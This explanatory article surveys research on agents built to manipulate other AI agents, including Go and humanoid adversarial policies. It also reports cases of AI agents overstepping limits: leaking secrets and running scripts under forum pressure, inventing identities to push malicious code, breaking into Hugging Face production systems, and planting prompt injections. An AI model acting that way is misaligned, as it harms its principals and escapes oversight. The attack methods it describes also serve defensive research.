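# AI agents built to manipulate other AI agents

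## What it means for one agent to manipulate another

Software agents increasingly trade on the same exchanges, bargain with one another over prices, review one another's code and post on the same forums, and someone can build an agent solely to exploit the others in these encounters. A small example comes from a hackathon at the software company AE Studio, where testers gave coding agents a broken pricing service to repair and a private access token, with explicit instructions to keep the token secret. The agents could ask for help on a forum, where 24 other AI agents demanded that they post the token and run an installation script in exchange for help. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports that over 181 trials the coding agents posted the token 15 percent of the time and ran the script 24 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent and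 zero on an ordinary help forum. Most of the leaked tokens came from two of the nine models, so the averages are a poor guide to how any particular model behaves.

An agent here is a program that observes an environment and chooses actions in it, such as a trained game player, a trading algorithm or a language model with tools. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In the example, the coding agent's principal is whoever owns the pricing service. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. The forum agents are called adversarial agents, or adversaries, because someone trained, programmed or instructed them to make another agent act against its principal's interests. The coding agent is the victim, although the loss falls on its principal. The forum agents only posted messages, as any forum member could, and did not break into any system.

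### The game, and why a fixed victim makes it easy

Researchers usually model such encounters as a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the two names as interchangeable. When two cars approach a junction, for example, the state is the full situation at one moment, including the cars' positions and speeds and the colour of the light. In each state, every agent takes one action, such as braking or accelerating. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, based on the current state and both actions. Each agent then receives its own reward, a number that might rise with progress and fall sharply after a crash, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. If one side's gain always equals the other's loss, the game is zero-sum. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025)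 applies the same definition to language-model agents, for which an action can be a whole message.

Write *s* for the state, *a* for the adversary's action, *b* for the victim's action, and T(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability that the next state is s′. Now suppose that the victim's policy π no longer changes. In any state it picks action *b* with a set probability π(b | s), and the adversary can fold those probabilities into the transition rule:

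T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The victim's action no longer appears on the left-hand side, so the adversary can treat the victim as part of its environment. The adversary's reward can be rewritten in the same way. The result is a Markov decision process, the one-agent problem that ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) already solves.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, built their attack on this step. Their adversary needs no access to the victim's internal weights and learns by playing against the victim many times and observing its actions. The paper justifies assuming a fixed victim by noting that developers of safety-critical systems validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Freezing the model also lets an attacker train against a victim that doesn't change. If the victim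 keeps learning, this simple form of the reduction fails, because the adversary's current moves alter the policy it will face later.

### Best response and exploitability

The best response to a fixed opponent is the policy that earns the most against it. In a two-player zero-sum game, the value of the game is the average result when both sides play optimally. A policy's exploitability is how much more than this value a best-responding opponent earns against it.

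Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. Against an opponent who always throws paper, the player loses with rock, ties with paper and wins with scissors, for an average score of −0.50 + 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 per round. An opponent who always threw rock would break even, and one who always threw scissors would lose 0.25 per round, so always throwing paper is a best response. The value of the game is zero, because a player who throws each sign a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. The first player's exploitability is the gap between that value and its score against a best response, which is 0.25 per round. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) also defines the measure for a single player. In *Approximate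 Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) average the losses of both players, which also gives 0.25 if both use this strategy.

Ordinary matches can miss this kind of weakness. Timbers and colleagues trained a simple learning program at Leduc poker, a miniature form of the game, and set a much stronger program against it. The stronger program won 0.72 per game on average. An opponent they trained specifically against the simple program won about 2.2 per game (4.46 summed over the two seats). The stronger program played well in general but was not designed to exploit one particular opponent's weaknesses.

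The measure has limits. Nobody can compute an exact best response in a game the size of Go, which has roughly 10^170 decision points, so researchers train an approximate one. Its winnings give only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the victim is robust. Exploitability is also a poor guide to general skill. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs. Outside zero-sum games, losing to a best-responding opponent need not be a fault. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a partly cooperative activity such as driving. For example, a careful driver is right to give way to a reckless one, even though doing so loses time.

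### Four channels of influence

A threat model is a description of what an attacker knows, controls and wants. In Gleave and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can observe the victim's actions without limit, controls only the opposing player, and wants to win. Settings differ most in what the attacker controls, which can be any of four channels.

The simplest way for one agent to manipulate another is to take actions that the victim observes. A driver can swerve in front of another car's camera but cannot delete a building from the picture. A trader can send orders that appear in a rival algorithm's data feed but cannot alter anyone else's orders. Spoofing, which is placing orders that the trader means to cancel, uses only the trader's own orders.

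An agent can also be manipulated through the messages it reads. Language models are especially exposed to this because their principal's instructions and a stranger's text both arrive as words. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where the agent will read it and words it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested such text in replicas of six websites, including Amazon and Gmail. The attacks succeeded in an average of 25 percent of tasks across six models, ranging from 13 percent for GPT-5 to 43 percent for DeepSeek-R1, both since replaced by newer models.

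A message can also manipulate an agent without giving it any instruction. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a test at the security company Check Point in which an agent could finish a report only by opening a forbidden folder, while ten teammates posted updates to a shared board. Violations fell from 33 percent of runs to between 9 and 17 percent when teammates argued for breaking the rule. They rose when teammates visibly reversed their own course, from 44 percent with no reversals to 98 percent with eight. Check Point scripted the teammates and tuned the scenario so that the agent started out undecided, which probably made the effects larger than they would be elsewhere. An adversary that learns by trial and error would still find the second tactic quickly, even if its builder had not thought of it.

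The third channel is the data that a victim learns from. An adversary can lose a few early rounds on purpose so that the victim draws the wrong lesson, or write a falsehood into a memory that several agents share. The damage can continue after contact ends because the victim applies what it learned to interactions that don't involve the adversary.

The fourth is reputation and identity, which includes ratings, track records, claimed roles, and Sybil accounts, the multiple identities that one party runs and presents as independent. SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests* covers tests that the UK's AI Security Institute described in August 2026. In them, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented online identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The target was a human and the attempt failed, but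 an agent that reviews code would face the same trick. Accepting a false identity and acting on it are separate failures. The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump* recounts a case for which the security start-up Codewall is the only source. Codewall says that its agent held 28 rounds of conversation with "Jack", a recruiting platform's voice agent, and at one point posed as Donald Trump. By its account, Jack answered "Mr. President", but its guardrails held.

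### Neighbouring problems

Most early attacks on reinforcement-learning agents altered the victim's input directly, such as by changing pixels in its camera image. The equivalent attack on agents that use tools is to falsify the tools' results. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put a program between an agent and its tools to rewrite what the tools return. When one of ten search results was a planted passage, five models from 2024 misjudged 40 percent of factual claims, compared with 8 percent without tampering. This kind of attacker needs some control over the victim's sources of information, and a defender can try to secure those sources. Authentication does much less against an adversarial agent that changes what the victim observes through real actions, such as swerving a car.

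A trap on a web page also differs from an adversarial agent in that it stays the same whatever the visitor does. Google DeepMind researchers call such content "AI agent traps" and sort it into six types, according to SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Researchers Map Web Attacks Against AI Agents*. An adversarial agent can watch how the victim responds and try something else. Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* reports that an automated attacker from the Swiss university EPFL spread a harmful goal over several adapted requests and succeeded about twice as often against some models as a single request did. The distinction isn't sharp, because agents can set traps too. Some agents in the British tests left prompt injections for other AI systems to find.

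Harm can also arise between agents that nobody built to attack one another. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into the production systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face after trading notes through a shared software cache. None had been told to corrupt its peers, but Laurmaa quotes a message in which one agent acknowledges that the exploit was out of scope and continues, "task impossible, peers doing it."

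The research agenda *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025; substantially revised April 2026) treats manipulation between agents as a question of where the intent comes from. A human may have specified the hostile goal, the behaviour may have emerged from training, or a human may have set a broad aim and left the methods to the agent. The damage can look identical in all three cases, but the remedies differ. For example, restricting who may use a system does not help if the behaviour came from a badly designed reward in training.

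Schroeder de Witt's larger claim in the agenda is that securing each agent separately does not secure the system they form. The clearest evidence offered is an experiment by Jones and co-workers on generating vulnerable code. Claude 3 Opus, with strict safeguards, and a Llama 2 model without them each succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. An attacker who gave the hard but innocent-looking pieces to Claude and the objectionable ones to Llama succeeded 43 percent of the time. Schroeder de Witt advises defenders to follow a rule from conventional computer security, which is to assume that all compromised agents are colluding and treat them as one powerful adversary. The agenda also lists ten kinds of threat, from covert collusion to cascading failure. The list deliberately includes attacks that multi-agent systems make possible but that few people have yet carried out, so it doesn't show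 how often such attacks happen.

### Where competition ends

Game theory does not distinguish beating an opponent from manipulating them. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws paper against an opponent who favors rock is best-responding, and exploits a habit the opponent already had without influencing them. Influence alone is not enough to show manipulation, since a poker bluff works by planting a false belief and the rules of poker allow it.

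Writers therefore use different criteria for manipulation. Schroeder de Witt looks at the terms of the exchange, and counts it as exploitation when agents use advantages in computing power, data or trust to coerce peers into costly work without fair compensation. By that standard, an agent could exploit a victim that made no mistake. Gleave and colleagues instead ask whether the adversary wins by playing the game well or by producing observations that make the victim play badly. To test this, they hide the adversary's position from the victim and replay the match. A normally skilled opponent should do better against a blinded victim, so if the adversary does worse, its success depended on what the victim saw.

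The second standard is easier to apply than the first because it relies on an experiment rather than a judgement of fairness. The experiment requires an input that the researcher can hide while leaving the task intact. An agent can't negotiate without seeing the other side's messages, so the nearest equivalent for language-model agents is a control group that interacts with an ordinary counterpart instead of the adversary, such as the coding agents that AE Studio sent to a normal help forum.

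## Simulated humanoid players and the first adversarial policies

Sandy Huang and co-workers made one of the early attacks that altered a victim's input directly. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), they changed what trained policies saw by amounts too small to affect a human viewer, and the policies performed much worse. In the video game Pong, according to MIT Technology Review, one altered pixel in the video frames made the program lose reliably. Adam Gleave, then a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that this kind of attack did not seem realistic. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), he said that anyone with that much control over a robot's sensors has much easier ways to break the robot. He and his colleagues designed an attack in which the adversary has a body in the same game as the victim and can influence the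 victim only through that body.

### The games and the victims

Gleave and colleagues took both the games and the victims from OpenAI, where Trapit Bansal and co-workers had built them for *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), a study of how competition can teach agents complex movement. Gleave told Filan that using another team's victims seemed fairer, because nobody could then blame the results on his own team training them poorly.

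The players are jointed figures in a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out in which the goalkeeper must stay close to the goal. In Sumo Humans, two humanoid wrestlers compete in a round arena, and the winner is the one still standing after the other has fallen. Sumo Ants has the same rules but uses four-legged wrestlers.

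At every time step of the simulation, each player chooses how to move its joints. It observes the position and speed of those joints, the contact forces on them, and the position of its opponent's joints. The opponent's position is described by 24 numbers for a humanoid and 15 for an ant. An adversary that never touches the victim can influence it only through those numbers.

The OpenAI team trained the victims by self-play. Players learned in pairs, each competing against randomly chosen older versions of the other. Training lasted between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. These opponents were all trying to win, so one might expect the training to produce players that are hard to beat.

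### Training an opponent for one victim

The attack starts by freezing the victim's policy, which turns the game into the one-agent problem described in the previous section. A new policy, which at first moves at random, plays a match as the opponent. It receives a positive reward if it wins and a negative one if it loses or draws. It gets no reward for standing upright, approaching the runner or saving the ball, so every way of winning counts equally. Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard learning algorithm, then makes the actions that preceded good results more likely. It limits how far the policy can shift in one update, so that a few lucky matches don't undo earlier learning. The cycle then repeats with another match.

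Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million time steps, between 1.5 and 3 percent of the number used to train the victims. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. The whole project took more computation than this, because the researchers first tried 100 combinations of training settings and then trained five adversaries for each victim and kept the best. The attack does not use the victim's weights, but OpenAI had published them, so the researchers could run the victim on their own machines as often as they liked.

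The clearest success came in You Shall Not Pass, where the adversary beat the runner in 86 percent of matches, compared with 47 percent for a normal blocker. The adversary never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend also writhes on the ground. A talk by Gleave and colleagues gives figures for only one pairing, in which this goalkeeper won 93 percent of matches, compared with 80 percent for a normal goalkeeper.

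Sumo Humans was harder, because a wrestler that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the arena. One of the three victims fell over in 88 percent of matches while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62 and 45 percent of matches against the other two, less often than normal opponents did. Under the original rules, which the victims had trained with, a player that fell before any contact got a draw. Gleave and colleagues made this a loss so that an adversary could win without touching its opponent.

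In the reported penalty shoot-outs, the adversary plays the goalkeeper. Gleave told Filan that the team tried both roles in early experiments and then concentrated on the goalkeeper, which seemed to work a little better. He explained that a goalkeeper wins if the kicker malfunctions, whereas an adversarial kicker would have to disable the goalkeeper and still score. He suspected that such a kicker exists but that reinforcement learning would struggle to find it.

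Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an informal re-run of the experiments, found broadly the same results with somewhat lower numbers. Its adversaries won 71 percent of matches in You Shall Not Pass and up to 81 percent in Kick and Defend. In Sumo Humans, they won 70, 12 and 36 percent against the three victims, so the result there depends heavily on the victim.

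### How the adversary wins

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar opponent would beat the victims as the adversary did, using two controls, one that moves at random and one that lies limp. Both are as far from a normal opponent as the adversary is. The random one looks much like the adversary, but training has selected the adversary's movements for their effect on one victim. In You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, the controls won less than 1 percent of matches. In Kick and Defend they won between 30 and 50 percent, so some kickers there fail fairly often without any attack.

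In the hidden-position test, outlined in the previous section, the researchers left the runner's policy unchanged but replaced the 24 numbers describing its opponent with constant values typical of the start of a match. The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47 to 78 percent, but it won 99 percent of its matches against the adversary. The adversary's 86 percent win rate against the sighted runner therefore came from what the runner saw, not from any physical obstruction.

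Extra information never harms an ideal reasoner, which can ignore whatever it doesn't need. These victims could not ignore their opponents, and a larger view of the game gave an adversary more ways to influence them.

The test is less conclusive outside You Shall Not Pass. Gleave and colleagues found a similar trend in the other games, but Safe RL Team did not. In its re-run, blinded victims in those games generally did worse against both adversaries and normal opponents. The team attributes this to the games describing the opponent's position relative to the victim. If those numbers stay constant while the victim moves, the opponent appears to move with it, which is itself an unusual observation. The team believes the original experiment corrected for this and its own did not.

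Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations of the victims' networks, meaning the outputs of their internal units, over 20,000 time steps against a normal opponent. They fitted a statistical model to these activations and used it to calculate how probable the activations from other matches were. Matches against the adversary produced the least probable activations. This is weaker evidence than the hidden-position test, because activations against the random opponent were only slightly more probable, yet that opponent almost never won outside Kick and Defend. In Sumo Humans, even some normal opponents produced activations as improbable as those against the random opponent. Unusual activations seem to accompany the attack, but they don't explain why one unfamiliar opponent wins and another loses.

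The last piece of evidence is that the adversary did much worse in Sumo Ants, where it controls 15 of the numbers the victim observes, than in Sumo Humans, where it controls 24. If the adversary wins through what the victim sees, controlling more numbers should give it more room to find a damaging combination. But as Gleave conceded to Filan, ants are also steadier, since they have four legs and a low centre of gravity, while a humanoid has to balance constantly. The ants might have resisted because they are hard to topple.

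Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran a cleaner comparison in Simple Push, a game played by two moving points. A defender knows which of two landmarks is the true target, and an aggressor has to work this out by watching the defender. They found no adversarial policy with the standard attack. They then let the players send each other one of 50 meaningless symbols, leaving the rules for movement and scoring unchanged. With this channel, an adversary in the defender's role scored almost twice as much as the defender trained through self-play.

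The same study found adversaries in Laser Tag, a simple grid game with no added channel, although some victims resisted them. Having few observed dimensions makes an attack harder but not impossible. The Simple Push result can also be read as ordinary bluffing, since the defender feints toward the wrong landmark.

### Retraining the victim

Gleave and colleagues tried the obvious defence, training the victim further against the adversary, in the game You Shall Not Pass. A runner trained only against the adversary learned to beat it but lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. A second runner trained for 20 million time steps, splitting its matches evenly between the adversary and a normal blocker. The adversary's win rate against this runner fell from 87 percent to about 10 percent, but the normal blocker's rose from 48 to 57 percent, so the runner had lost some ordinary skill.

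The researchers then froze the retrained runner and trained a new adversary against it. In the match-up shown in the talk by Gleave and colleagues, the new adversary won 88 percent of matches, about the same share as the first adversary had won against the original runner. It also beat the original runner, which it had never trained against, 76 percent of the time.

The new adversary wins differently, by lying across the runner's path and tripping it. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, takes this as a sign that the retrained runner is meaningfully more robust, since it no longer falls over just from seeing its opponent. That seems right, although the runner would still lose nearly nine matches in ten. Tripping a runner is close to what a blocker is supposed to do, so by the researchers' own standard the second adversary depends less on manipulation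 than the first.

### Why self-play left the gap

A player trained by self-play learns to handle the opponents it meets, and those opponents resemble one another. Each blocker in training learned to stop a runner that could already cope with earlier blockers, and standing in the way worked well. The runner therefore had little chance to learn how to handle a blocker lying in a heap. The attack instead starts with a blocker that behaves randomly and trains it to find whatever works against this one runner.

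There is also a mathematical reason. Proofs that self-play converges on optimal play assume that the game is transitive, which means that one can rank the policies so that a higher-ranked one always beats a lower-ranked one. Football and wrestling look transitive, because professionals reliably beat amateurs. The results in You Shall Not Pass form a loop instead:

- The adversary beats the normal runner (86 percent).
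- The normal runner narrowly beats the normal blocker (about 52 percent).
- The normal blocker beats the blinded runner (78 percent).
- The blinded runner beats the adversary (99 percent).

In a loop like this, as in rock-paper-scissors, a player can learn to beat its latest opponent without getting any closer to being unbeatable. Self-play can also settle in a local equilibrium, where neither player would gain from a small change in behaviour but one of them would gain from a drastic one.

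Gleave admitted some sympathy for the victims. He told Filan that if someone could erase his memory after every game of chess and keep playing him, they would probably find a position where he reliably does something stupid.

If victims are vulnerable because their experience is narrow, training against more varied opponents should help. Czempin and Gleave trained victims against populations of opponents that differed only in their random starting point. In Laser Tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million time steps on average to beat victims that had trained for 25 million through ordinary self-play. Victims trained against 20 to 80 opponents generally took longer to beat, and larger populations helped more. In Simple Push, adversaries no longer outscored the self-play baseline, and using more than two opponents made no significant difference. Every opponent needs as much training as the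 victim, so a population of 80 multiplies the computation by 81. In Laser Tag, a population of that size delayed successful attacks but did not prevent them.

### Later versions of the attack

The first experiments covered one family of games, and the victims were competent but not champion-level players. Czempin and Gleave summarise several extensions from 2021. Wu and co-workers added a training objective based on how much attention the victim pays to the adversary. Guo and co-workers attacked players in partly competitive games, including StarCraft II. Kuutti and co-workers trained cars to cause crashes with simulated self-driving vehicles. The attack worked even when they restricted it to collisions that the victim could have prevented, which excludes crashes that a reckless driver could cause however well the victim drove.

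In *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), the adversary trains a second network to imitate the victim. It uses this copy to predict the victim's next actions and considers the predictions when choosing its own. The method has since worked against much stronger players. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports a 97.3 percent win rate against a program that plays at a superhuman level. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint from July 2025, uses large language models in the attack.

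### Neutral agents

In all the games above, the adversary is the victim's opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked whether a bystander could do the same damage. Their adversaries share the victim's environment but have no part in its task, like an unrelated car on the same road. They imagine, for example, a company that wants a rival's self-driving cars to crash.

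A bystander has a harder learning problem than an opponent. It cannot use the reverse of the victim's reward as its own, because that reward is private and the game may not be zero-sum. Peng and colleagues therefore list the ways the victim can fail, such as suffering damage or running out of time, and build the adversary's reward from them with weights the attacker sets by hand. The bystander also sees only part of the environment, so it can't tell during an episode (one complete attempt at the task) how badly the victim is doing. It finds out whether the victim succeeded only when the episode ends.

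To fill in the steps between, the researchers train a second network with a running memory of what the bystander has observed. If R is the reward at the end of the episode, *o*_t is what the adversaries observe at step *t*, and M(*o*_t) is the network's estimate of the reward earned at that step, training minimises

(R − Σ_t M(*o*_t))²

The network learns to estimate each step's share of the final result, and the adversaries train on those estimates. On one StarCraft II map, this cut the training needed from 18 million episodes to 2 million.

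Peng and colleagues tested the attack in StarCraft II battles and in a simplified driving simulator with three adversarial cars. In the StarCraft II battles, the victims fight the game's built-in program, and the neutral units cannot directly harm the victims.

| Task | Victim's success without attack | Victim's success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One colossus against 30 zerglings | 100% | 10% |
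| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Driving on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| Driving through an intersection | 72% | 28% |

The drops are large, although the two driving results contradict the paper's text, which claims a fall from at least 95 percent to at most 10 percent in every setting. More adversaries generally did more damage, and victims with harder tasks were easier to disrupt.

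Retraining involved the same trade-off as in You Shall Not Pass, but it was more severe. On another map, retraining raised the victims' success under attack from zero to 80 percent but cut their success in undisturbed play from 95 to 35 percent. PATROL, a retraining method designed for two-player zero-sum games, brought the single marine's success rate back to 82 percent, but it fell to 38 percent after the researchers changed the number of adversaries and trained them again. With CAMP, a defence against tampered inputs, the marine's success rate was 6 percent.

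It is doubtful how much of this would carry over to a real road. Some of the assumptions are modest, since anyone may drive on a highway and the attacker needs neither the victim's weights nor its reward. But at one minute per episode, 2 million training episodes would take nearly four years of continuous driving, and after each one the attacker would have to find out whether a stranger's car had completed its trip. Peng and colleagues argue that developers cannot quickly retrain a driving system because it needs millions of episodes, but an attacker with no copy of the victim to run in simulation would have the same problem.

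The StarCraft II victims were also easy targets in one respect, because every third-party unit they met in training had moved at random rather than with a purpose. The study didn't include a test like the hidden-position one either, and its success rates cannot show whether the neutral agents misled the victims or simply got in their way. For the driving tasks, the rates also include crashes that even a careful driver could not have avoided, without separating them from the others.

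## The Go program KataGo and opponents trained to beat it

The simulated wrestlers and goalkeepers in the previous section were competent but well below human level, and a stronger player might not have fallen for the same tricks. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. Unlike the simulated players, KataGo also searches ahead before each move, which gives it a chance to catch a mistake before making it.

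In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it. Either player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in a row. The player who controls more of the board wins. An adversary can only place stones or pass, so it has far fewer ways to confuse its opponent than a humanoid that can writhe on the ground.

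David Wu trained KataGo by self-play and released it in 2019. Its neural network has a policy output, which assigns a probability to each possible next move, and a value output, which estimates the chance of winning. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is about as strong as a weak professional when it plays directly from the policy output. It normally uses both outputs to search ahead. Search is usually measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. Wang and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman above 128 visits per move.

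### Searching against a model of the victim

The attack again starts by freezing the victim, here KataGo's network of June 2022. The attacker can run that network on any position but doesn't use its weights. Anyone can do this with an open-source program.

KataGo's search method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts at the current position and walks down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain, which the network then evaluates. When the searching player is to move at position *x*, the walk follows the move *c* with the highest value of

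V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions examined so far after move *c*, π(c) is the probability the policy output gives *c*, S is the size of the tree below a given position, and α is a constant. The V term favours moves that have looked good so far. The rest of the formula favours moves that have a high π but that the search has explored little. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the moves worst for the searching player, using that player's own network to find them.

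Assuming that the opponent will play as the player would works in self-play, where the opponent is a copy of the player. Against a victim with a blind spot, this assumption makes the search discard traps that the victim would fall for but a sensible opponent would escape. Wang and colleagues therefore changed how the search handles the victim's turns. On those turns, their adversary runs the victim's network on the position and draws a move from its policy output. The rest of the search then looks for the best way to exploit the moves that KataGo is likely to play.

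This model of the victim leaves out the victim's own search, so it underestimates KataGo. A more accurate variant runs a complete search at each of the victim's turns, but this multiplies the adversary's computation by the victim's number of visits. The researchers found five games in which the adversary had a winning position against KataGo at a million visits and then gave it up. The more accurate variant found the right move in all five, although one position needed 100,000 simulated visits.

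The adversary's network started random and learned only from its own moves in games against the frozen victim. A random player almost never beats KataGo, so the researchers used a curriculum of progressively stronger victims. The adversary first played a weak early network from the old KataGo networks that Wu publishes, and moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the June 2022 network playing without search, the researchers raised the victim's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

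### The passing exploit

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, or about 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo dominates. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and the adversary wins on points.

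The opponent wins because of how computers score Go. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which the researchers used with a small modification, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones. KataGo could capture the opponent's stray stones and claim the area, but it passes before doing so. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's average prediction after its final move was a win by about 135 points, when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

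Passing was a real error under the rules KataGo was playing by. Some Go players objected that its loss was a technicality, since two humans would agree that the stray stones were dead, remove them and award KataGo the game. On this view, KataGo had perhaps learned to pass as a human would. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style scoring. The network also receives the rules as part of its input, and it had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others.

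The exploit is still narrow. When KataGo used eight visits, the win rate of the adversary, using its standard search, fell to 15 percent, and at 32 visits the adversary could no longer exploit it. The researchers also wrote a rule that stops KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves are inside its own safe territory. With that rule, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. But the rule created a new weakness, because in some positions whoever moves first loses stones, so passing is correct. Another adversary learned to steer games into those positions.

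### The circular-group exploit

Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack against KataGo with the passing rule switched on. The new adversary captures a large group of stones, which wins the game under human scoring too.

In a typical game, the adversary opens so badly that within ten moves KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 90 percent. Around move 20, the adversary builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that link up into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or more, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could still save its stones easily, for example by capturing the small group inside, and a person who has played for a few months might find the move. But KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late. Its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before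 the capture.

The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. Its results against KataGo without the passing rule were as follows:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. With the passing rule on, the adversary won 95.7 percent of games at 4,096 visits, so the rule had little effect on the result. Timbers and colleagues developed a similar attack at about the same time and won 65 percent of games against a copy of the Go program AlphaZero at 800 visits. However, Wang and colleagues could not establish whether that copy was superhuman.

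This adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, much more than the passing one. Wang and colleagues put that at 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up study by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), uses a higher estimate for KataGo, which lowers the share to 10 percent. Much of the training compute went to the victim's searches late in the curriculum. A version trained with about half the compute already won 94 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

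More search helps KataGo. In each of ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, a Go expert on the team identified the last position from which KataGo could still have won. At 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions, while at 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. But the fully trained adversary, which had practised against victims with more search, sets longer traps. In its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the decisive mistake, compared with 6.4 in the earlier version's wins at low search. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost at a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five when allowed a billion visits for each.

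### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero (eight wins) and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo (five wins), two other superhuman programs. The wins were few, but the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary was also handicapped because its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

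Humans transferred the attack more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the exploit without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on the KGS Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the exploit against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. FineArt is closed-source, but an attack developed on an open-source program still worked against it.

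One of KataGo's weakest networks resisted some versions of the attack better than its strongest. This early network made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the threatened group. The team's expert does not think the network understood the danger.

### Training KataGo on the attack

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions in which the circular exploit was under way. He later added more positions. By May 2023 the original adversary had stopped winning, losing all 50 test games against a KataGo network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved networks, and it won 47 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

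Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo's later networks and tested two further defences: repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different network architecture. The table shows how the new attackers performed. Their training compute includes that of the adversaries they started from.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost as share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
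| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Circular | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Circular | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Circular | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Circular | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Circular | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Circular | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds, unfamiliar attacker | Circular | 512 | 81% | 5% |
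| Vision transformer | Circular | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

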